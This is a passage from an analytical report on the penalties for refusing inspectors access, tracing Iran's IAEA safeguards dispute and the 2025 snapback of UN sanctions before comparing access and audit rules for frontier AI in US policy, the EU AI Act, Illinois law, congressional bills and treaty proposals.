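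Secrecy is a better argument than safety for withholding the paperwork. In its November 2025 resolution the Board asked Grossi to include the "locations" of Iran's enriched uranium in his reports. His reports go to all the governors, including the American one, and the Board made his June 2026 report public six days after its date. Anything Iran disclosed about where its uranium had survived would therefore have reached a government that had just tried to destroy it. Iran raised the point in a letter to the agency that autumn, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Board could have dealt with this by asking for the locations to stay with the inspectors. The concern justifies bargaining over who sees the data, but not giving the agency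 nothing.

Article 76(d) of Iran's agreement provides for that kind of bargaining in unusual circumstances, and a military attack clearly qualifies. In the summer of 2025 Grossi said the agency was ready to take Iran's security concerns into account when settling how inspectors would enter the damaged sites (IAEA, 2026). The Cairo agreement was in substance the kind of arrangement the article provides for, since it took account of those concerns while staying within the safeguards agreement. Iran ended it after ten weeks. On 29 January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Iran replied on 2 February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and did not propose other limits.

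Iran's law of July 2025 suspends cooperation, which goes further than limiting access. In June 2026 the Board adopted Grossi's position that no state can suspend or amend its safeguards agreement on its own. The agreement has no clause allowing a pause. Iran could give notice that it is leaving the NPT, as North Korea did, but it has not. It told the agency in November 2026 that it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards "as soon as the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it". One of those conditions is that the American president stop threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. If threats justified suspending inspections, the suspension could last as long as an enemy was willing to make them, which is also when other governments most want to know what Iran is doing.

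### The claim that the report had no legal basis

On the day of the vote, Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the report "lacks a legal basis" and would politicise a technical matter. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said there was nothing to report because the supposed violations had resulted from the attacks.

Baghaei's argument cannot be right about the finding, which the Board adopted the day before the first bomb fell and which concerned conduct going back to 2019. It has more force against the later complaints about access, which the Board added to the file without a new finding. The report's legal basis is the June 2025 finding and the Statute, which requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. Iran's mission also repeated the 2005 complaint that the Board had voted without consensus, but the Statute does not require consensus.

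The charge that the Board acted politically is harder to dismiss. Baghaei complained that the Board demanded compliance without acknowledging the attacks, and the resolutions of November 2025 and June 2026 do not mention them. The first describes a five-month loss of access and the second a year-long one, but neither explains how it began. Governments that wanted Iran to accept the Board as an impartial judge had a reason to mention the attacks. The omission does not make the report unlawful, because the Statute does not require the Board to apportion blame for the circumstances of a breach.

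### The Security Council, October to December 2026

The day after the Board's vote, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that the UN was already having trouble enforcing the sanctions it had restored. Seven weeks later, on 27 October, the Council met to discuss the report. Bahrain, Denmark, France, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States had asked for the meeting, and Russia and China tried to prevent it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). They failed because the veto does not apply to procedural questions such as whether to meet.

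Grossi asked Iran to give the agency access "without any further delay". He also told the Council that since June 2025 the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. That was reassuring, but the agency could not see the uranium. Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, denounced the Council's silence after the American and Israeli attacks. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the report as largely symbolic, since Russia and China could veto any sanctions.

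Access did not improve afterwards. In a report of 13 November, Grossi's staff called the lack of information a proliferation concern that needed fixing "with the utmost urgency", and Iran told the agency that talks about monitoring could not proceed under threat. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". They pointed out that the agency had been unable to track the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

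The Council met on Iran again on 7 December. Russia and China objected once more, and Pakistan and Somalia declined to support the meeting, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026). Darzi argued that the Council had no grounds to consider the matter because resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 deal, expired in October 2025. Even if he is right, that does not affect the Board's report, which the IAEA Statute required regardless of resolution 2231. Three months after receiving the report, the Council had adopted no measure in response.

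## Consequences agreed in advance: the return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025

UN sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September 2025, almost a year before the Board of Governors reported Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China could not veto their return because the Council had agreed to the procedure ten years earlier. When it endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal in resolution 2231, it agreed to lift its sanctions and added a way to bring them back without a veto, which diplomats call snapback.

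### How snapback works

The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the resolution. Its procedure has four steps.

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
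3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, its six resolutions of 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.
4. The notifying state can stop the process by telling the Council before then that the issue is settled.

The Council votes on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so a single permanent member can bring them back by vetoing it. Normally a permanent member can protect a friendly government by vetoing new sanctions, but under this procedure a member that opposes the sanctions has nothing to veto. The Council could still "decide otherwise" in a separate resolution, though any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that too.

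The notifying state does not have to prove anything or obtain a finding from the IAEA. The Council expressed only an "intention" to take the views of the states involved into account.

Russia and China accepted all this in 2015, probably because the clause was narrow. It was temporary, covered one country and could only restore sanctions that both had voted for. Unless the old sanctions had already returned, the whole resolution would lapse on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue. Under paragraph 27, the deal sets no precedent for any other state.

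### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in 2018 but sent the Council a snapback notice in August 2020. It pointed out that paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States as a participant in the deal, and that no clause removes a state that leaves. Nearly all the other Council members answered that a state that had publicly ended its participation was no longer a participant.

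The wording gave the American argument some support. But the argument would let a state abandon its own commitments under the deal and still punish Iran for breaking Iran's. The Council's presidents declined to put a draft to the vote, and the UN Secretariat did not restore the sanctions lists. The United States declared that the sanctions were back in force, but most governments ignored this, and the next administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Snapback does not require a majority in the Council, but it does require other governments and UN officials to accept that a valid notice started it.

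### August to October 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the deal, so the same objection did not apply to them. They sent their notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, they offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium stock and returned to serious negotiations.

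The threat may have had some effect, since Iran signed the Cairo agreement on inspections twelve days after the notice. Russia presented this as proof that Iran was meeting the conditions, but the Europeans were not satisfied.

On 19 September the Council voted on the draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so the result did not depend on a Western veto.

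A week later Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The draft failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. France's representative said Iran had not met "a minimal demand" to disclose where some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. Slovenia and Sierra Leone objected that the draft asked Iran for nothing specific in return for the extra time. The Europeans also had little time to wait, because they would have lost the power to restore the sanctions after 18 October 2025.

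The six resolutions came back into force on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They again require Iran to stop enriching uranium and to give the IAEA the access it requests. Iran calls their return "null and void" and has not given that access.

### Separate from Article XII.C

Snapback responds to a breach of the 2015 deal, and a government starts it, not the IAEA Board. It is separate from the procedure in Article XII.C. The deal set limits that Iran's safeguards agreement does not contain, such as a cap on its stock of enriched uranium. Iran could therefore exceed these limits without breaking its safeguards agreement, even while inspectors were monitoring it. A finding of non-compliance with the safeguards agreement does not start snapback.

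In 2025 the two procedures ran at the same time, and the Europeans relied on the agency's work. Britain later told the Council that more than 60 IAEA reports over six years had detailed Iran's nuclear escalation, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, a transcript of a meeting in mid-2026. But the Europeans used the reports as evidence about the deal, and they could have acted without the Board's finding.

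The Council had adopted the six resolutions after the Board reported Iran in 2006, so snapback restored penalties that that report had helped to produce.

### Two permanent members deny that it happened

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia had already called France, Germany and the United Kingdom "chronic violators" of the deal and said they had no legal grounds to invoke the clause. China blamed the American withdrawal, which in its view had left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance.

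The complaint about the American withdrawal is historically fair, but it doesn't make the notice invalid under the resolution. As Britain's representative said, paragraph 11 requires only a notice from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance. It does not require the notifying state to have complied with the deal itself. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" the parties to try the deal's own dispute procedure first.

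Russia and China also argue that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue is therefore no longer on the Council's agenda. They have used this argument to oppose repeated meetings, including those on the Board's report. But under paragraph 9 the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have returned, so the argument works only if snapback was invalid.

The UN Secretariat sided with the Europeans. It treats the sanctions as reapplied on 27 September 2025 and has put the sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia called this position "erroneous and unlawful". In 2020 the Secretariat left the lists unchanged, which is the main practical difference between the two attempts.

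### The veto of September 2026

The UN sanctions on Iran returned without a working system for monitoring them. The six restored resolutions provide for a sanctions committee, made up of all Council members, and a panel of independent experts to investigate violations. The Council has to agree on the experts by consensus, so Russia and China could block them without casting a veto. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the committee still had no chair a day after the Board's vote of 9 September 2026.

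The dispute over the Iran sanctions also kept the Council from agreeing on who should lead its committees in 2026. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). In June Liberia had proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime.

The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, and the United States proposed extending it for a year. On 17 September eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Nichols (2026) notes in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the vetoes ended the mandate before any expert had worked under it.

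Resolution 2231 protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but the renewal of the panel a year later was an ordinary vote that a veto could block. No rule could make Russia and China vote for the renewal, though France argued that resolution 1929 was legally back in force and required the Council to act on the panel's mandate, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

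The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said that the two countries wanted "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that the United States accuses Russia of buying ballistic missiles from Iran and of sending it attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the restored resolutions. The accusations come from an opponent of Russia, and the panel that might have tested them does not exist. Russia also took its legal position before the alleged helicopter delivery. Still, a government that rejects the sanctions has good reason to oppose experts recording any violations it commits.

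The sanctions remain in force, at least for governments that recognise them. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) suggests that Western governments might set up their own monitoring team, as they did after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea in 2024. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that by 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions. Such a body could publish its findings, but it could not require Russia or China to cooperate.

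The sanctions have become a bargaining tool. On 17 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad that provided for diluting Iran's enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. A few weeks later, France told the Council that only a lasting agreement would make it possible to consider lifting the sanctions. By September the talks had not produced such an agreement, and the war was at a stalemate.

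### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Snapback applied only to Iran, for ten years. Goldschmidt has proposed a permanent rule for every state that the agency finds in non-compliance. Before any particular case arose, the Security Council would adopt a general resolution under Chapter VII setting out what follows a report from the Board. He has proposed a separate resolution for states that leave the NPT.

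The fullest version is in Goldschmidt's *Dealing Preventively with Non-Compliance* (2008), which includes a draft of the resolution. It would work in stages.

1. When the IAEA reports a state, the Council "shall forthwith adopt" a resolution obliging that state to give inspectors much wider access, if the agency asks for it.
2. The Director General reports within 60 days on whether the state is complying. If it is not, the Council orders it to suspend all conversion, enrichment and reprocessing, including research.
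3. If the state still does not comply, the Council orders all other states to stop supplying it with military equipment and to end military cooperation.

The Council would then decide on further measures in the usual way. Goldschmidt chose an arms cut-off because it would pressure the government without hurting the population.

Goldschmidt has changed the order of the measures over the years. In his 2007 paper, suspension of sensitive work came first and applied to every reported state. His 2008 draft is the mildest, because a state that opens its sites can keep its enrichment plants running. In his 2018 version, suspension again applies at once, the state must also accept separate safeguards agreements for all its nuclear facilities, and the Council chooses the sanctions at the end.

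### What the inspectors could do

The wider access would follow a model text that Goldschmidt calls the Temporary Complementary Protocol. It builds on the Additional Protocol and removes limits that had delayed the agency in Iran.

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors who go to a place the state has not declared may at first only take environmental samples. They may not formally look around until the results, which take months, have failed to resolve the question. Goldschmidt says this is why the agency settled for a "visit" to the Parchin military site, which at least allowed inspectors to look around.

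There was also no general deadline for giving inspectors access. The agency asked to see the Kalaye Electric workshop in February 2003. Iran refused. In March it opened part of the site but said it had no keys to one of the buildings. Inspectors got full access in May and permission to take samples only in August, after Iran had altered the premises considerably. The agency mentioned another site, at Lashkar Ab'ad, in May 2003. Iran dismantled its laser enrichment equipment there the same month, and inspectors arrived in August.

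Under the temporary protocol, the state would have 24 hours to provide access to places, people and documents. Inspectors could record interviews, take photographs, copy documents and remove originals for forensic tests. They could use their own vehicles and open a permanent office in the country. The state would have to give reasons for rejecting an inspector. It would also have to declare any work on designing nuclear weapons. It could ask for arrangements to protect military or commercial secrets, provided these did not delay the inspectors. If a delay defeated the purpose of a visit, the agency would tell the Board at once.

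Goldschmidt argues that this adds little to the access the Statute already grants on paper. A binding Council resolution would remove the need for the state to agree.

The drafts are less clear about when the extra access ends. Under the resolution it lasts until the agency concludes that the whole country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, but under the protocol it ends when the Board confirms that the issues behind the case are resolved. The resolution's test is far harder to meet and could keep a state under special inspection for many years.

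### Why settle it in advance?

Goldschmidt's main evidence is the delay over Iran. More than three years passed between the Board's first requests in 2003 and the Council's binding order for access in December 2006, and even that order did not define the access in detail. By then Iran had built much of what the Board had wanted to prevent.

He also thinks the rule would have made the Board act sooner. If a report had made suspension compulsory, Iran could not have offered to suspend voluntarily in November 2003 in return for a delay. Governments that feared sanctions would have known that a report would not bring them at that stage.

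This is plausible for Iran but less so in general. A bigger automatic consequence gives an accused state's friends more reason to prevent a finding. South Korea lobbied hard against a report in 2004, even though a report then carried no fixed penalty. Goldschmidt replies that no Board member has a veto, and that Libya suffered no harm from its report. He adds that a state that confesses and cooperates would face no economic or political sanctions. Under his 2007 and 2018 versions, though, even that state would have to stop its sensitive nuclear work, which a country with a large nuclear industry would consider harmful. The 2008 draft handles this objection best.

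### Why the Council has not adopted it

Ford at first doubted that the Council could use Chapter VII to address a hypothetical future case, but found no persuasive legal reason why it couldn't (*The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"*, 2009). Goldschmidt cites two general resolutions as models, a 2001 resolution on terrorism and a 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

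Ford thought the real obstacle was political. An automatic rule would move the decision from the Council to the IAEA Board, and he saw no reason why Russia and China would give up the power to protect a state like Iran. He also distrusted the Board, because he had attended its meetings on Iran from 2003 and watched it delay a report he thought the Statute required. Another former American official, Bennett Ramberg, had proposed a schedule that went from a demand in the first week to a trade cut-off in the third and military action in the ninth. Ford thought this schedule asked far too much and would let a state escape by correcting only the violations that inspectors had caught.

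Ford's description of automatic rules fits snapback better than it fits Goldschmidt's draft. Under the draft, the Council has to adopt a specific resolution at every stage, and Goldschmidt says that the permanent members would keep their vetoes. The words "shall forthwith adopt" would put pressure on them, but a single veto would still stop the process.

| | Snapback | Goldschmidt's draft of 2008 |
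|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Iran | Any state reported for breaking its NPT safeguards agreement |
| Starts with | A notice from a state in the 2015 deal | A report by the IAEA |
| The Council votes on | Keeping sanctions lifted | Ordering wider access |
| Effect of one veto | Sanctions return | No order |
| Lasts | Until October 2025, unless used | Indefinitely |

The draft would therefore have done little for the inspectors in Iran after June 2025. It takes effect only when the Board reports a state to the Council, and the Board did not report Iran for 15 months. Russia and China could then have vetoed the access order. To work like snapback, the general resolution would have to grant access as soon as the Board reports a state, and keep it in place unless the Council voted to end it. Ford expected the permanent members to refuse that kind of rule, and the quarrel since 2025 has given Russia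 and China another reason to do so.

Ford thought a modest version had a chance. It would add only extra inspection rights and lasting safeguards on the state's facilities, with no penalties. This would help the agency do its existing job and take less away from the Council. He supported the idea but wrote that he was "not exactly holding [his] breath".

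## Penalties for refusing access in AI laws and treaty proposals

In every nuclear case, the party that shut inspectors out was a state, and only other states could act against it. So far, though, companies have built the most capable AI models, and a government can punish a company under its own laws without asking the Security Council. No treaty in force lets an international body inspect AI. The penalty for refusing access therefore depends on where a company does business, and in most places the law sets none.

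### Voluntary testing by government institutes

The United States tests frontier (most capable) models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes CAISI as the federal government's "voluntary testing ground". In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. It announced the agreements but did not publish them. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 without statutory powers, also tests what developers choose to share.

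AI safety institutes from several countries formed an international network in November 2024 to compare methods and run joint tests. The network has no inspectors and no right of entry, so nobody can refuse it access in the way North Korea refused the IAEA. A developer that turns away a national institute may be breaking a promise, but it breaks no law. No body is responsible for finding breaches, and neither the company nor its home state faces a set penalty.

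In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a 30-day window for national security agencies to review the models with the strongest hacking abilities before launch. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers may decline the review, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

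The White House finished the detailed testing framework in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders could not tell about the framework, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. If it did, Britain's testers could lose access even though no developer had refused them. Outsiders also cannot check whether the framework sets any consequence for refusing access.

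### Pressure without a rule

Conner nonetheless calls the American system "de facto" licensing. In July the administration began deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

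A developer has reason to doubt that it can safely refuse access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 30 June.

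The export controls on Anthropic's latest AI models are not a precedent for punishing refusal, because Anthropic had not refused a test. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the reported weakness (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

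The shutdown still shows how much a government can harm a company it no longer trusts. Losing two leading products for eighteen days probably hurt Anthropic more than the fines in most AI laws would. But the order would be a poor penalty for refusing inspectors, because Anthropic could not have known in advance what would trigger or end it.

The order's legal basis was also weak. The government relied on export-control law, and it is unsettled whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server has received an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on 23 June. Rasser wants Congress to replace such improvised orders with a security review agency that has its own emergency powers. He expects critics to say that industry would capture the agency or politicians would misuse it. He answers that the June order already determined what the public could use on the basis of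 one company's unverified claims about another.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump. Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later.

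The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract and then show the auditor very little.

Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied advocacy groups objected to earlier promises of this kind in a letter to the Senate. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The objection applies equally to the accord, which does not specify what an auditor may see or what happens if a company refuses access.

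### The EU AI Act

Refusing access is an offence in the European Union. The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these do not show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to correct a failing, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

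The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" fails to answer an Article 91 request, gives the Commission incorrect information, or fails to make its model available for an evaluation under Article 92. Each is a separate ground for a fine, and the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous or that the company has something to hide.

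The AI Act states this rule explicitly, whereas Carlson had to infer a similar one for nuclear safeguards. The Act also avoids the wording that helped North Korea, since the Commission can demand access without the company's agreement.

The Commission has exclusive power to enforce these rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act, and the Commission's AI Office does the technical work. The company sees the preliminary findings and can reply before the Commission fines it. It can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A judge can therefore review the company's case, which is not possible for a state before the IAEA Board, but the company has no friendly governments to vote against the finding or delay the penalty.

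These powers took effect as planned on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. After four months, it is too early to tell how firmly the European Commission will use the powers against a company that resists.

A fine does not give inspectors access to the model, and a rich company might prefer to pay. Losing the European market is the stronger threat. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* lists the power to block market access alongside the fines, and notes that both apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so a company could block that measure by refusing the evaluation. But the Act does not set that condition for withdrawing a model from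 the market, so refusing would not protect the company from the harsher measure.

The powers cover models that companies place on the European market. A developer that keeps a model for its own use may fall outside them, and the Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The penalty always falls on the provider, so if the United States or China told a company to keep European evaluators out, the Commission could fine the company, but the Act would give it no power over the government.

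### Illinois

Illinois has the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

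Under Illinois's SB 315, failing to obtain an audit can bring civil penalties, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law also regulates the auditor's access, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A developer that hired an auditor but withheld records would probably have no valid audit and so be in breach.

The fines under the Illinois law are small relative to developers' revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, these are at most 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and the share is far smaller for the largest developers. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

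The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The attorney general receives a redacted copy of the audit report, so the state learns of a problem only if the auditor finds and reports it. California and New York laws require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but neither requires an audit, so companies have no auditor to refuse.

### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three competing proposals from members of Congress for a federal AI regulator, as they stood in early December 2026. None is law. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who examines a model and what happens if nobody can.

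| Proposal | Who examines the model | What a refusal would probably cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the company | Civil penalties, and a possible ban on release |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No approval, and so no release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | A block on the model if the government judges it dangerous |

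The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating an inspectorate. Its evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a developer can gain a great deal from a powerful model it never sells, and a rule that applies only at release would miss that model.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "civil penalties for violations" and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors did not give penalty amounts there or say whether refusing an evaluator access would itself be a violation. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

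Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and could not release it if it kept the examiners out. As with snapback, nobody would have to prove a breach or vote for a penalty. But withholding approval would not affect a company that was content to use the model in-house.

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. It grew out of a nearly 300-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which provided for penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A daily penalty suits a refusal better than a single fine because the total rises for as long as the company refuses, and could reach $365 million in a year.

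The July version of the bill required an annual independent audit, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, described a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. An examiner could then report on a developer's practices but would have no federal standard to judge them by.

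All of these penalties fall on companies. An American regulator could compel an American developer to grant access, but the bills do not give foreign or international inspectors any right to enter.

### Treaty proposals

Domestic laws cannot deal with a government that refuses outside inspection, which is the problem the IAEA was created for. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" address that problem, but many describe the inspections in much more detail than the consequences of refusing them.

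In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders gave wide publicity to the idea of an international authority for AI in a short post called *Governance of superintelligence*. The authority would be able to inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards in any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The post did not specify who would decide that a breach had occurred, by what vote, or what would happen to a state or company that refused access. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, has states report to one another and creates no international inspectors, so it does not address refusals.

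*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than individual firms, as meeting agreed standards of oversight. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A government that refused access to the organisation's auditors would be unlikely to be certified, so it would probably face these trade restrictions without any need for a Security Council vote.

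Each government would have to pass and enforce its own import ban. That would be easy enough against a small country but very costly against the United States or China, the two countries where it would matter most.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, a coalition of states would restrict research that advances frontier AI or could undermine the agreement's verification methods. Governments would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and running whistleblower programmes.

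MIRI's proposal separates covert violations, which its methods are meant to detect, from overt ones, which detection cannot prevent. Openly turning inspectors away is an overt violation. The response targets the state and begins with "standard tools of international pressure such as diplomacy and economic sanctions". Governments can use either tool without waiting for a common finding, which makes the response quick but lets each government decide whether to join in. MIRI acknowledges that it is hard to predict how well the enforcement measures would work. It also proposes building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, so there would probably be little to enforce in the first years.

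How much a refusal matters also depends on what others can learn without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten ways of detecting secret training runs or data centres into three groups. Methods in the first group, such as satellite images and intelligence, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Those in the second, including on-site inspections, need its approval, and those in the third rely on rules about advanced chips. Only the second group fails completely if the state refuses. The North Korean and Syrian cases suggest that methods in the first group can support a finding of breach, though a data centre's purpose is harder to see from above than a reactor's.

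*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the strategic arms reduction treaties between the United States and Russia, with their detailed technical limits and elaborate verification, as perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty between the main AI powers. New START, the last of them, gave each side the right to inspect the other's nuclear bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach for refusing to let inspections resume, and a month later Russia suspended its participation, alleging American non-compliance.

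The treaty had a joint commission where the two sides could talk, but no body that could rule on disputes. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. This deprived Russia of some information, but inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

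## What consequence of refused access would make AI inspection rights bind

An AI treaty that copied Article XII.C would send refusals of access to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can veto any penalty. The companies that build the most capable AI are based in those two countries. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII, so an accused permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

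The IAEA's Board has never found a state with a Security Council veto in non-compliance, because the NPT does not oblige the five permanent members to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. But states with a veto can also shield their allies, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes, and Russia and China did this for Syria.

A new council would have the same problem if it worked by consensus. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, creates an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China. Both must agree before inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site, which the host state must then open within 24 hours. Either government could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which neither could do on the IAEA Board. The draft partly makes up for this by letting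 both countries run their own checks and see all the data the treaty's technical staff collect.

For access rights to bind, a refusal needs a consequence that takes effect without a vote the refusing state can block. The consequence also has to deprive that state of something it cannot easily replace.

### Refusal as a breach in itself

The treaty should state that refusing access is a breach whatever the site turns out to contain, as Carlson argues it already is under nuclear safeguards. An AI inspectorate would need that rule more than the IAEA does, because a forbidden training run leaves less evidence. Inspectors found nuclear traces in North Korea and Syria, but the only evidence in a data centre may be files, which its staff can delete within hours.

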